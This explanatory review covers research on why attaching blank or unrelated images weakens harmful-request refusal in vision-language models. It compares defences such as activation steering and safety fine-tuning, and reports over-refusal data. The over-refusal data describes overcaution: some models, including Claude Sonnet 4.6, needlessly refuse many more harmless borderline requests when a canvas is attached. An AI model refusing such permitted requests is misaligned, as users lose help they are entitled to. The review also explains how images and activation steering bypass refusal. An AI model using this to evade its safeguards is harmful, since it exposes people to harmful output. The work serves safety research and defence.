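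The researchers compare layers by dividing p by the length of the shift, which gives the cosine between the shift and d. The cosine tends to be above 0.3 for answered harmful requests and below 0.1 for harmless ones. At a cosine of 0.3, only about 9% of the shift's squared length lies along d. The rest lies in other directions and could include the picture's ordinary content.

These values are not comparable with the higher value of 0.7 that Zou and colleagues found, because Zou's group used a different direction and averaged the shifts over many requests before computing the cosine. Averaging cancels much of what differs between requests, so it usually gives a higher value than computing a cosine for each request.

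The jailbreak direction does not seem to be specific to one dataset. Wei and colleagues estimated it separately for nine combinations of dataset and image type, and at layer 19 every pair of directions had a cosine similarity above 0.7. When they projected activations onto the direction, a random answered request lay further along it than a random refused one more than 85% of the time in the middle and deep layers. This result is partly circular on HADES, because the direction was estimated from that dataset, but the direction also separated answered requests from refused ones on other datasets.

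In those layers, p was larger for answered requests than for refused ones. This too is partly a consequence of the definition, which can be seen by writing the projection as two terms:

p = h(I, T) · d − h(T) · d

The first term is larger on average for answered requests because the researchers chose d to make it so. The difference remains after subtracting the second term, so answered requests were not simply further along d before the image was added. However, the groups depend only on how the model responded with an image. In Li and colleagues' 2024 test, LLaVA-1.5 gave harmful answers to about a quarter of the HADES requests without an image, so some requests in the "answered" group probably didn't need one to get past refusal.

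### Safety warnings in harmful answers

The other evidence that the model recognizes harm is the warning phrases that Wei and colleagues found in LLaVA-1.5's harmful answers. Some appeared where the text was harmless and only the image conveyed the harm. When an answer explains how to hack but also includes a warning that hacking is illegal, the model has evidently connected the request with harm.

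The keyword search overstates how often this happens. Besides words such as "illegal" and "unethical", its list includes general phrases such as "please note that" and "it is essential to". In the paper's example of a harmful answer, the model advises that "it is essential to cover your tracks". The search would count that sentence as a safety warning.

A warning at the end of a harmful answer shows that the model can associate the topic with harm, but not that it had done so when it failed to refuse. The model either refuses or complies at the start of its answer, and a warning at the end may be prompted by the harmful text it has just written.

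In Zhang and colleagues' phishing example, LLaVA-1.5 opened with a warning only when it had no image, which suggests that an image may weaken recognition of harm as well as refusal. One example proves little, but this could be tested by counting real warnings in harmful answers to the same requests with and without a blank image. If the image weakens only refusal, warnings should be about as common in both conditions.

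### What each account predicts for uninformative images

The three accounts lead to different expectations, though their authors do not spell all of them out.

| Test | Liu and colleagues | Zou and colleagues | Wei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request with a blank, noise or unrelated image | Similar loss from each | Loss from each, because any image makes the request seem safer | Some loss, but less than from a harmful picture |
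| Harmful request with a related harmful picture | About the same loss as from a blank image | The same loss, or less if the model notices the harm | Larger loss |
| Detecting harm in the same words with a blank image | No clear prediction | Harder than with text alone | About as easy as with text alone |

On the first row, the similar rates that LLaVA-1.5 showed with all three kinds of image fit the first two accounts well.

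The second row favours Wei and colleagues, because LLaVA-1.5 answered more of the HADES requests harmfully with related harmful pictures than with a blank one, although the judges were different. If the model judged the whole input by how safe it seemed, a picture of violence should have made it more cautious. The "seems safer" account could still hold if a matching picture makes the request look more like an ordinary question about an image, but the blank-image test does not show whether it does.

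Wei and colleagues also measured the projection in their series of noisy pictures. It was smallest for pure noise and grew, along with the rate of harmful answers, as more of the harmful scene became visible. It also grew when the same request came with a better-matching picture. Harmful content can therefore explain why some images weaken refusal more than others, but not why a blank image weakens it at all. Their closest evidence on that question is the projection for pure noise, since p is measured from the text-only activation. They discuss how the projection rises from its pure-noise value, but not how far noise alone moves a request's activation.

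The presence of any image may well cause a shift in LLaVA-1.5, which would explain the loss of refusals with blank, noise and unrelated images. Harmful image content that matches the request may well cause a further shift, which would explain the extra loss with harmful pictures. None of the accounts explains by itself why GPT-4V lost no refusals with a blank image, or why most of the newer models in Li and colleagues' 2026 study of individual neurons lose none either.

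### Correlation and cause

Researchers decide whether to attach an image, so experiments with identical text can show that a blank image causes harmful answers in LLaVA-1.5 and shifts its representations. It is less certain that the shift causes the harmful answers, because the clusters, probes, cosines and projections show only that the two tend to occur together. Both could result from some other change that the image causes.

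Testing that link requires changing the activation while keeping the input fixed. All three groups did this to restore refusal. Wei and colleagues also showed that moving activations along d makes the model answer requests it had refused, while random changes of the same size have almost no effect. This is good evidence that the direction influences refusal. But these experiments used harmful pictures with written keywords, so they don't show that a blank image acts through the same direction. They also don't show whether the model recognises the harm, since moving an activation towards "answer" could override refusal with or without that recognition.

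Zou and Wei's groups disagree about whether the model still recognizes a harmful request when an image is added. A better test would include harmless requests that the model refuses, such as some of XSTest's safe questions, and harmful ones that it answers without an image. Researchers could train one probe to detect harm and another to predict refusal, using text alone, and then apply both to the same requests with blank, noise and unrelated images. If the harm probe began to label harmful requests as harmless, that would support Zou and colleagues. If it stayed accurate while the refusal probe changed its predictions, that would support Wei and colleagues.

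An easier test, which needs no access to activations, would be to ask the model whether an openly harmful request is harmful, once with a blank image and once without, and check whether the answer changes.

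## What restores refusal when an image is attached

Researchers have restored refusal by editing a trained model's activations as it runs and by training the model further on examples of refusal. Editing activations also tests explanations of refusal loss. If a representation shift makes LLaVA-1.5 answer harmful requests, undoing the shift should return its harmful-response rate to the text-only level and no lower. The model should also refuse harmless requests about as often as it does without an image.

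### Undoing the whole shift

Liu and colleagues built the most direct test, a method called Cross-Modality Representation Manipulation, or CMRM. It has three steps:

1. Run the request twice, once as text alone and once with a meaningless image, and record the last-token activation in every layer.
2. Subtract the second activation from the first. The difference, v, points from the image condition back towards text.
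3. Run the request with its actual image and add v, multiplied by a strength α, to the last-token activation in every layer.

With I₀ for the meaningless image, this is

v = h(T) − h(I₀, T)

h*(I, T) = h(I, T) + α · v

The per-request version computes a new v for each request. The dataset version uses a single v for all requests, which the researchers estimated by applying the PCA method described earlier to the requests they had set aside and some harmless questions.

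A later equation in the 2024 preprint by Liu and colleagues subtracts v instead of adding it, and the 2025 conference paper still has this contradiction. In the earlier invented example, a blank image moved a harmful request from (1, 1) to (2, 4), so v is (−1, −3). Adding v restores (1, 1), while subtracting it gives (3, 7) and doubles the shift. In the paper's plot, the corrected activations move towards the text-only cluster, so the experiments presumably added v.

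The harmful-response rates with a blank image were:

| Model | Requests | Text-only (%) | Blank, no correction (%) | Blank, dataset version (%) | Blank, per-request version (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | VLSafe | 1.91 | 56.87 | 3.60 | 1.24 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | VLSafe | 0.68 | 38.51 | 7.21 | 2.25 |
| ShareGPT4V | VLSafe | 4.13 | 52.36 | 1.58 | 5.52 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | JailbreakLLMs | 12.73 | 23.94 | 9.47 | 4.17 |
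| LLaVA-1.5-13B | JailbreakLLMs | 3.03 | 16.29 | 8.71 | 6.06 |
| ShareGPT4V | JailbreakLLMs | 10.23 | 23.86 | 6.44 | 6.06 |

On VLSafe, the correction removed most of the loss in all three models. For blank images, this result is almost built into the per-request version. At α = 1 it gives the text-only activation, so the model should refuse much as it does without an image.

The photographs are a better test because the correction should preserve their content. With VLSafe's photographs, LLaVA-1.5-7B's rate fell from 61.53% to 5.41% using the dataset version and to 3.15% using the per-request version. This supports the assumption that a harmless photograph weakens refusal in much the same way as a meaningless image. A vector computed from VLSafe alone also reduced the 7B model's rate on JailbreakLLMs with a blank image to 4.55%. Much of the shift therefore seems to be common to different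 requests.

JailbreakLLMs fits the explanation less well. The 7B model's corrected rate was 4.17%, far below its text-only rate of 12.73%, and undoing the image's effect cannot explain a drop below the text-only rate. In the 13B model, the corrected rates stayed above the text-only rate.

The method may correct too much because it edits every layer. Each layer's correction carries over to the next, so if v comes from uncorrected runs, later layers remove a shift that earlier ones have already partly removed. Correcting only layers 5 to 24 gave most of the benefit, leaving LLaVA-1.5-7B at 16.94% on VLSafe, compared with 4.32% for all 32 layers in the same experiment.

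Some of the safe answers are also not useful as refusals. Liu and colleagues show the 7B model's replies to a request about using skis to hurt people. With the per-request version at α = 0.7, the model explained that this would be inappropriate, but at α = 1 it replied, "I'm sorry, I'm not sure what you mean." Their judge would score both replies as refusals.

The researchers measured only small losses on harmless tasks. LLaVA-1.5-7B's score on questions about everyday photographs fell from 79.2 to 78.7 with the dataset version and 77.3 with the per-request version. On ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, it fell from 68.0% to about 66% with both versions. Neither test focuses on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so these scores do not measure over-refusal well.

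### Removing one component

At full strength, CMRM removes the entire shift that a meaningless image causes. Two later methods remove only the part of the shift along one chosen direction, to keep more of what the model gains from the image.

Zou and colleagues call theirs ShiftDC, for Activation Shift Disentanglement and Calibration. The model first writes a caption for the image, and the researchers compute the shift m from the captioned text to the same text with the image. They then project m onto their safety direction s, which runs from harmful to harmless text, and subtract the result:

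h′ = h(I, T) − [(m · s) / |s|²] · s

Wei and colleagues use the jailbreak direction d instead, which runs from refused to answered harmful requests. Their method, JRS-Rem, measures the shift from the request without a caption:

h′ = h(I, T) − (Δh · d) · d

JRS-Rem estimates d from 50 answered and 50 refused HADES samples. It makes the correction only if the cosine between Δh and d is above 0.2, so that it doesn't affect most harmless requests.

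The invented example shows how differently the three methods can restore refusal. As before, the first number measures how harmless the request seems, and the second measures how inclined the model is to answer. s is at (4, 4) and d is at (0, 1). We assume the blank image's caption adds nothing.

| Method | Amount subtracted | Activation afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | None | (2, 4) |
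| CMRM | (1, 3) | (1, 1) |
| ShiftDC | (2, 2) | (0, 2) |
| JRS-Rem | (0, 3) | (2, 1) |

If the model refuses whenever the second number is below 3, all three corrections restore refusal, but only CMRM returns the request to its text-only activation. ShiftDC makes the request seem more harmful than it did as text alone, and JRS-Rem leaves it seeming as harmless as it did with the image. So a drop in harmful answers isn't enough to tell whether the image had changed how harmful the request seemed, how inclined the model was to answer, or both.

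Zou and colleagues tested ShiftDC on MM-SafetyBench, using requests reworded so that the harmful content was in the picture. When the pictures combined generated images with written keywords, ShiftDC reduced the harmful-response rate from 70.5% to 43.6% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 72.4% to 44.6% for MiniGPT-4-7B. Both reduced rates are lower than the models' rates for openly harmful text without an image (49.2% and 52.7%), but the comparison is rough because the requests were worded differently.

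The gains were larger on FigStep, a benchmark that presents harmful instructions as text inside an image. LLaVA-1.5-7B's rate of harmful answers fell from 62.4% to 8.5%. In both tests, the researchers counted every answer without a refusal phrase as harmful.

After the correction, the models were also about as accurate at judging whether inputs with images were safe as they were with text alone. Zou and colleagues take this as evidence that they have repaired the model's perception of safety. But the formula itself explains some of the improvement. Since m is the difference between the two activations, taking the component along s gives

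h′ · s = h(captioned text) · s

The correction moves the request to the same position along the safety direction as the captioned text. If the caption describes a bomb, the model gets that information in words, which could help it notice harm it had missed in the picture. Results from such pictures are weak evidence about blank images, which have no harm to describe and were not included in the defence tests.

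In the paper's own tests, ShiftDC had little effect on harmless tasks. LLaVA-1.5-7B's score on MM-Vet, which tests open-ended questions about images, went from 30.5 to 30.4. The rate at which models misjudged harmless inputs as unsafe rose by at most 1.6 points, for ShareGPT4V on MM-Vet. The inputs were ordinary questions about images, so the tests don't measure over-refusal of requests that only sound harmful.

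Wei and colleagues then compared all three corrections on LLaVA-1.5-7B. The text of the requests was openly harmful, and each came with a generated picture and a written keyword. RedTeam2K is a collection of 2,000 harmful requests, and MME tests perception and reasoning with yes-or-no questions. The first three results are harmful-response rates, and the last three are scores on harmless tasks.

| Correction | HADES (%) | MM-SafetyBench (%) | RedTeam2K (%) | MM-Vet | ScienceQA (%) | MME |
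|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.9 | 81.4 | 49.8 | 32.1 | 64.0 | 1,754.9 |
| CMRM, per request | 74.5 | 48.7 | 51.0 | 15.3 | 45.2 | 679.8 |
| ShiftDC | 72.9 | 45.7 | 42.5 | 30.0 | 64.1 | 1,573.0 |
| JRS-Rem | 12.4 | 11.7 | 21.9 | 31.6 | 64.0 | 1,754.9 |

CMRM's weaker safety results make sense because it corrects for a blank image, and related harmful pictures seem to weaken refusal further in LLaVA-1.5. The drop in performance on harmless tasks is harder to explain. With CMRM, LLaVA-1.5-7B's ScienceQA score fell about 2 points in the CMRM developers' test and almost 19 in this one. The two groups probably implemented CMRM differently, perhaps partly because of the contradictory equations. The group testing CMRM was also promoting a rival method, so an independent comparison would be useful.

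ShiftDC's results suggest that its direction depends on the dataset used to estimate it. Wei and colleagues estimated s from MM-SafetyBench, and the correction reduced harmful answers by 36 points on that benchmark but by only 12 on HADES. JRS-Rem depended less on its source dataset. Estimating d from MM-SafetyBench or RedTeam2K instead of HADES changed its rates by at most 1.7 points.

JRS-Rem has the best results on these requests, but this comparison does not show whether it repairs refusal loss from a blank image. In the series of increasingly noisy pictures, pure noise produced the smallest projection onto d, so some requests with an uninformative image could have projections below the 0.2 threshold and get no correction. Lowering the threshold to zero would correct more of them, but doing so reduced LLaVA's ScienceQA score from 64.0% to 59.3%.

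### Whether a correction removes the cause

The strongest evidence that d influences refusal comes from changing activations by different amounts. Removing half of the jailbreak-related component reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's rate on HADES from 84.9% to 46.2%, and removing all of it reduced it to 12.4%. Removing a component of the same size in a random direction left the rate at 84.2%. When Wei and colleagues moved refused requests along d, the model gave harmful answers to 68 to 80% of them, compared with at most 1.6% after random changes.

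These results do not show that an image caused the loss of refusal by moving activations along d, because pushing activations towards refusal should reduce harmful answers whatever made the model willing to give them. Wei and colleagues suggest that changes along d might also help against text-only jailbreaks, where there is no image to cause a shift.

*Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini, June 2026) introduces Modality-Agnostic Refusal Steering (MARS), which raises refusal without removing the image's shift. MARS computes a refusal direction from text alone by averaging the model's activations on harmful prompts it refuses and subtracting the average on harmless prompts it answers. It then uses this direction on requests with images.

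Activations for harmless images also pointed strongly towards refusal, so pushing along the direction without an adjustment made models refuse harmless inputs. D'Incà and colleagues therefore calculate the average activation for 128 randomly coloured images with no content and subtract it from each request's activation. If the result points towards refusal, they push the original activation further that way, in one layer and only for the first generated token. Otherwise they leave it unchanged. They use the subtraction only to decide whether and how far to push, so the part of the activation that comes from having an image stays in place.

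They tested five newer models by asking for captions of safe and unsafe images from a dataset called ViSU. Refusal rates were:

| Model | Unsafe images, before (%) | Unsafe images, MARS (%) | Safe images, before (%) | Safe images, MARS (%) | Safe images, MARS without subtraction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2 | 43.3 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 4.0 |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.2 | 68.1 | 0.1 | 7.3 | 99.2 |
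| InternVL 3.5 8B | 11.2 | 70.4 | 0.5 | 10.3 | 63.9 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 14.2 | 78.5 | 0.1 | 2.2 | 14.8 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 22.9 | 51.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 5.3 |

The last column shows how much the coloured images help. Molmo2 refused almost every safe image without the subtraction and 7.3% with it, which is still far above its original 0.1%. InternVL 3.5 refused one safe image in ten. Four models kept their accuracy on MMMU, a test of questions across academic subjects, but Qwen3.5 lost a quarter of its score, falling from 50.8% to 38.2%. That is a large drop for what D'Incà and colleagues describe as modest over-refusal.

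MARS also increased refusal in LLaVA-1.5-13B, which had refused only 33% of the harmful text prompts used to find the direction. Its refusal rate rose by 28 points on unsafe ViSU images and by 32 points on HADES pictures with neutrally worded requests. A direction found from text can therefore trigger refusal in LLaVA even with image vectors in the input, which is good evidence that the refusal behaviour remains usable. The tests do little to explain how the image suppressed it, and none of them paired an openly harmful request with an uninformative image.

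### Training the model to refuse with images

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights instead of correcting each request. VLGuard, a dataset that Zong and colleagues built for safety fine-tuning, contains 977 harmful images with refusals and 1,023 safe images. Many of the safe images come with both a harmless question and a harmful one, and the harmful question usually has little to do with the picture. These examples pair a harmful request and an ordinary picture with a refusal, a combination that LLaVA's training lacked.

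Liu and colleagues compared CMRM with two versions of this training. One added VLGuard to the model's original training data, and the other used it to fine-tune the finished model. With a blank image, LLaVA-1.5-7B's rate on VLSafe fell from 56.87% to 0.00% with the first version and 0.11% with the second. The highest rate across both sizes of LLaVA-1.5, both request sets and all three kinds of image was 2.65%. VLGuard is therefore the most effective of the remedies tested directly on uninformative images, although it needs extra training and CMRM does not.

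The cost was more refusal of harmless requests. In *Do We Really Need Curated Malicious Data for Safety Alignment*, Wang, Guan and colleagues (2025) measured this with XSTest's text questions. They also changed the VLGuard data to find out which parts of it mattered. All their versions except "VLGuard alone" included 5,000 ordinary training examples. The results for LLaVA-1.5-7B were:

| Fine-tuning data | Harmful answers, MM-SafetyBench (%) | Harmful answers, FigStep (%) | Harmless XSTest questions refused (%) | Unsafe XSTest questions refused (%) |
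|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.37 | 100.00 | 8.0 | 75.5 |
| VLGuard | 0.18 | 0.00 | 22.8 | 96.5 |
| VLGuard with random harmless images | 0.18 | 0.00 | 20.8 | 93.0 |
| VLGuard alone | 0.05 | 0.00 | 48.0 | 99.0 |
| Harmless questions with refusals as answers | 5.60 | 0.20 | 9.6 | 82.0 |

Training on VLGuard nearly tripled how often the model refused harmless questions. Zong and colleagues found that Vicuna, the model's backbone, refused 26% of the same questions, so the training may have returned the model to roughly its backbone's level of caution. When the training data included no ordinary examples, the model refused almost half of the harmless questions.

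LLaVA-1.5-7B learned to refuse requests that came with harmful images about equally well whether it was trained with harmful pictures or random harmless ones. The same was true of most of the models, but a version of LLaVA-NeXT based on Llama 3 still gave harmful answers to 38.4% of FigStep prompts after training with unrelated pictures.

The final version also left out harmful requests. Wang and colleagues replaced one harmless answer with a plain refusal in each of 2,000 conversations from LLaVA-Med, a medical image dataset, and mixed these conversations with the 5,000 ordinary examples. The resulting model refused far more of the harmful image requests than before, but only slightly more of XSTest's harmless questions. They conclude that safety alignment is "not lost but rather obscured" by training on images.

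The result suggests that the model could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones, because the refusals in its new training data were all for harmless questions and could not have taught it the difference. But the model may instead have learned to refuse when a picture looks unusual. FigStep's images consist of writing, and many of MM-SafetyBench's include it, so they look unlike most everyday photographs. The model could therefore do well on both benchmarks without recognising harm. XSTest would not reveal this, because its questions have no images.

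Some models also lost accuracy on harmless questions about images. Yi-VL-6B's score on VizWiz, a set of questions about photographs, fell from 66.2% to 47.9% after the training with medical questions and to 59.3% after VLGuard. LLaVA-1.5-7B's score stayed at about 55 to 56% after either one.

Wang and colleagues attribute the loss of refusals to a bias in the training data, which almost always showed the model complying. This explanation fits LLaVA, whose language model was trained on such examples. But teaching a model to refuse more often would probably reduce harmful answers even if the loss had another cause. The bias also cannot be the only cause, because MiniGPT-4 lost some refusals with a blank image even though its language model was frozen.

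## Newer models: a blank image lowers, leaves or raises refusal

A blank image does not always lower refusal. VLGuard training cut LLaVA-1.5-7B's rate of harmful answers on VLSafe with a blank image from 57% to zero. Several newer models lose no refusals even as released, and some refuse more often with a blank image than without one. The best evidence comes from two studies from August and September 2026, which together tested 19 models, 18 of them newer than LLaVA-1.5.

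### Ten open models

In their 2026 study of neurons, Li and colleagues tested ten open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. Six join an image encoder to an already trained language model, as LLaVA does. The other four are natively multimodal, meaning their developers trained them on images and text together from an early stage.

Each model received 472 harmful requests in eight conditions. Four of these were no image, a white canvas, random noise and an unrelated COCO photograph. The other four used a harmful picture or showed the request as writing in one of three styles. GPT-4o judged the replies and was told to count bare warnings and evasive non-answers as refusals, so it would probably score a reply that only described the white canvas as a refusal.

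| Model | Text-only refusal (%) | Blank (%) | Noise (%) | Unrelated photograph (%) | Text-only to blank (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2 | 71.8 | 73.9 | 77.3 | −7.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.7 | 85.2 | 84.5 | 90.9 | −5.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6 | 98.3 | 98.5 | 98.9 | −1.3 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3 | 91.2 | 90.1 | 94.2 | −1.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97.8 | 97.0 | 98.1 | 99.2 | −0.8 |
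| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 98.5 | 98.3 | 98.3 | 98.5 | −0.2 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 90.9 | 90.9 | 92.5 | 92.7 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.0 | 98.5 | 99.2 | 99.8 | +1.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5 | 98.2 | 98.9 | 99.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 85.6 | 95.6 | 97.1 | 99.3 | +10.0 |

The blank image lowered refusal in GLM-4.1V and Qwen2.5-VL-7B and raised it in Qwen3-VL-2B and Gemma-4-31B. With the image attached, GLM-4.1V complied with 35 more requests and Qwen2.5-VL-7B with 26 more, while Qwen3-VL-2B complied with 47 fewer. The other six models changed by 1.5 points or less, which could be due to chance.

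The two models that refused less often still changed far less than LLaVA-1.5. The odds of a compliant answer rose by a factor of 1.5 in GLM-4.1V and 1.7 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, while the odds of a harmful answer from LLaVA-1.5 on the HADES requests rose by a factor of 3.3. The comparison is rough because the requests and judges differ.

Noise and blank images gave refusal rates within about 2 points of each other in every model. All ten models refused more often with an unrelated photograph than with a blank image or noise, though in some the gap was only a fraction of a point. Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused as often with a photograph as with no image. LLaVA-1.5 showed no consistent order among the image types on plain requests, so the kind of uninformative image may matter more in newer models.

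Li and colleagues' choice of requests limits what these rates show. They started with 992 suitable requests and kept those that at least eight of the ten models refused as plain text, which removed more than half. This left little room for refusal to rise and could make an image look more damaging than it is. If an image switched some responses at random between refusal and compliance, the refusal rate would fall, because the set was chosen to have more refusals than compliant responses. Small falls are therefore weak evidence of refusal loss, while the rises in Qwen3-VL-2B and Gemma-4-31B occurred despite this bias. The filter also removed the less clear-cut requests, where an image might have more influence.

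### The neurons behind refusal

Li and colleagues then looked for the parts of each model that produce refusals. A neuron, in their sense, is a single number in one layer of the network, and each model has about a million of them. The search used text alone and had three steps:

1. They compared activations for harmful requests that the model refused with those for harmless requests that it answered. They kept the roughly 2,000 neurons that differed most.
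2. They took the top 500 and replaced each one's value in turn with its average on harmless requests. A neuron counted if this lowered the probability of a refusal at the start of the answer clearly more than the same change did in 300 control neurons.
3. They held the confirmed neurons at their harmless averages and repeated the search twice, because other neurons can take over when the first ones stop working.

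The search found between 48 and 130 neurons per model, or roughly one in 10,000. Li and colleagues then held all of a model's confirmed neurons at their harmless averages and tested the 472 requests again. Refusal fell by an average of 43 points across the eight conditions, and from 93% to 6% in Qwen3-VL-2B. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, changed by at most 0.3 points in the seven models they checked.

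They repeated the search with harmful pictures and neutral wording and found zero to nine neurons per model. Disabling these neurons had little effect on refusal of openly harmful requests. In these ten models, refusal seems to depend mainly on a small set of neurons that respond to harmful text, even when an image is attached.

The size of the effect varied widely. Refusal in Qwen3.5-9B fell by only 8 points, and a comparison with a search for stock phrases suggests that its neurons mostly control how the model words a refusal. The model still declined, but used "I cannot" or "I'm sorry" less often.

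The result helps explain why the wording matters more than the picture in these models, but not why a blank image changes refusal in some of them. The blank image could be altering the activity of these same neurons or acting somewhere else. Li and colleagues did not compare the neurons' activity with and without a blank image. Making that comparison in GLM-4.1V, where refusal fell, and Qwen3-VL-2B, where it rose, would directly test whether these neurons are involved.

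### One canvas, eleven models

Zhang and colleagues tested four commercial models and seven open ones. They gave each model the same requests with and without a white canvas, and used the same image file for every request. Their LLaVA-1.5-7B test was the replication in which harmful answers rose by 39 points. The table covers the other ten models, with 100 requests in each condition. The harmful requests come from the harmful part of OR-Bench, and the borderline ones are harmless questions from the same benchmark that sound as if they might be harmful.

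| Model | Harmful answers, text-only (%) | Harmful answers, blank (%) | Borderline requests refused, text-only (%) | Borderline requests refused, blank (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18 | 0 | 12 | 63 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 1 | 12 | 46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11 | 5 | 11 | 34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14 | 13 | 16 | 13 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2 | 1 | 53 | 82 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Not tested | Not tested | 4 | 13 |
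| InternVL3-8B | 5 | 2 | 48 | 55 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4 | 7 | 38 | 37 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 2 | 2 | 72 | 80 |
| Pixtral-12B | 48 | 81 | 4 | 2 |

When the canvas was attached, 37 answers from Pixtral-12B, which Mistral released in 2024, became harmful and four became harmless. The odds of a harmful answer rose by a factor of 4.6, close to the 5.4 for LLaVA-1.5 in the same study. A large refusal loss can therefore also occur in models newer than the first open assistants of 2023.

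Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed in the opposite direction. All 18 of its harmful answers became harmless with the canvas, and no harmless answer became harmful. The falls for GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite were smaller, at five and six answers, and GPT-4o mini's could be due to chance. The changes in Gemini 2.5 Flash, InternVL3 and the three Qwen models were no larger than chance would produce.

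Both 2026 studies tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, and their results are compatible. In both studies, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave harmful answers slightly more often with a blank image. The three extra harmful answers in Zhang and colleagues' test could be chance, but they are consistent with the 5.5-point drop in refusal in the larger August test.

Models that already give almost no harmful answers cannot improve much. To avoid this limit, Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL-8B on 100 harmful tasks from HarmBench, written plainly or disguised in one of three ways.

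| Form of the request | Harmful answers, text-only (%) | Harmful answers, blank (%) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 17 | 7 | 0.002 |
| Set theory | 52 | 40 | 0.029 |
| Formal logic | 51 | 46 | 0.44 |
| Computer code | 63 | 73 | 0.052 |

The canvas made the model safer on requests written plainly or as set theory. It may have made the model less safe on requests disguised as code, although ten answers is borderline evidence. Whether the canvas makes a model more or less safe could therefore depend on the form of the request as well as on the model.

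### More refusals of harmless requests

Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 12% of the borderline harmless requests without an image and 63% with the blank canvas. Refusal rose by 34 percentage points in GPT-4o mini and by 23 in Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, but hardly changed in Gemini 2.5 Flash. Among the open models, only Qwen3-VL-8B showed a similarly large rise.

The blank image had little effect on how often most of these models refused ordinary instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o mini each refused 2% with or without it, and Qwen3-VL-8B went from 2% to 5%, but Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rose from 1% to 14%. In most of the affected models, the image mainly changed responses to requests that were already near the line between answering and refusing.

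When Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with 30 requests from each of the benchmark's ten categories, refusal rose by 52 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 36 for GPT-4o mini, close to the first results. It rose by 35 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, about 1.5 times the first result. Refusal rose in every category for every model, but by widely varying amounts. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, it rose by 80 points on deception and 20 on unethical conduct.

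These results also change how to read the August figures for Qwen3-VL-8B. A blank image raised the model's refusal rate only from 97.0% to 98.5% on Li and colleagues' harmful requests, but by about 30 points on borderline requests. A model that already refuses nearly every harmful request can therefore become much more cautious with little change in its refusal rate on those requests. The other models whose refusal rates stayed near 100% may have changed in the same way, but only a test on borderline requests would reveal it.

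Li and colleagues also measured over-refusal, but with ordinary questions from Dolly, a collection of harmless instructions. A blank image raised over-refusal by no more than about 3 percentage points in nine of the ten models. In Qwen3-VL-2B, which also refused more harmful requests with a blank image, it rose from 6.1% to 15.3%.

Unrelated photographs raised over-refusal further in every model. Qwen3-VL-2B refused 37.1% of ordinary questions with a photograph attached, and Gemma-4-31B refused 19.2%, up from 1.8% without an image. Some of the increase may reflect confusion rather than caution, since a photograph gives the model more to be confused by than a blank canvas does. A model could reply that the photograph has nothing to do with the question, and the judge might count that as a refusal.

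Whether the extra caution is worth its cost depends on how many requests are harmful. Zhang and colleagues calculate how many times worse one harmful answer would have to be than one needless refusal for the canvas to break even. With π for the share of requests that are harmful, this is

k = [(1 − π) / π] × (rise in refusals of harmless requests / fall in harmful answers)

For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the second part is 51/18, or about 2.8. A harmful answer would have to be about 26 times as bad as a needless refusal if one request in ten is harmful, and 280 times as bad if one in a hundred is.

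The formula treats all harmless requests as borderline, though. Claude did not refuse ordinary instructions more often, so π should be the harmful share of sensitive requests only. Harmful requests presumably make up a larger share of sensitive requests than of all requests, which would lower the break-even figure. These figures don't describe a real decision to attach blank images, but they show that a small fall in harmful answers can come with many more refusals of harmless requests when most requests are harmless.

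### What the controls rule out

Because a blank canvas is an unusual attachment, Zhang and colleagues repeated the borderline test with a line drawing of a rabbit. In this run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 10% of the requests without an image, 64% with the canvas and 58% with the rabbit. The rates for GPT-4o mini were 13%, 43% and 44%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refused 11% without an image, 34% with the canvas and 63% with the rabbit. Blankness therefore did not cause the increase in refusals, although the choice of image made a large difference for Flash-Lite.

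Comparisons between images gave similar results. Flash-Lite's refusal rate was 22 points higher with a black canvas than with a white one of the same size, and 30 points higher with an image of a typed caption about a mountain landscape than with a blank image of the same shape. The caption added 28 points in Claude Sonnet 4.6 but only one point in GPT-4o mini. To check that these results did not depend on one unusual file, the researchers made three drawings and three captions. In Claude and Flash-Lite, all six raised refusal well above the level for a blank image.

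Larger blank canvases raised Qwen3-VL-8B's refusals more. Compared with text alone, refusals rose by 23 points with a white canvas 256 pixels wide and by 36 points with one 1,536 pixels wide. Grey and black canvases followed the same pattern. The model turns larger images into more vectors, so the longer input could have been the cause. To test this, Zhang and colleagues replaced the image with neutral filler sentences containing about as many tokens as each canvas. The model refused 54% of the requests with nothing added.

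| Tokens added | Refusal with filler text (%) | Refusal with a white canvas (%) |
|---|---|---|
| About 64 | 47 | 73 |
| About 260 | 50 | 76 |
| About 2,310 | 54 | 86 |

Filler text never raised refusal above 54%, so input length does not explain why an image raises refusal in Qwen3-VL-8B. The caption test on LLaVA-1.5 left open whether length explains that model's refusal loss, because a caption is much shorter than an image, and nobody has run the equivalent filler test on LLaVA.

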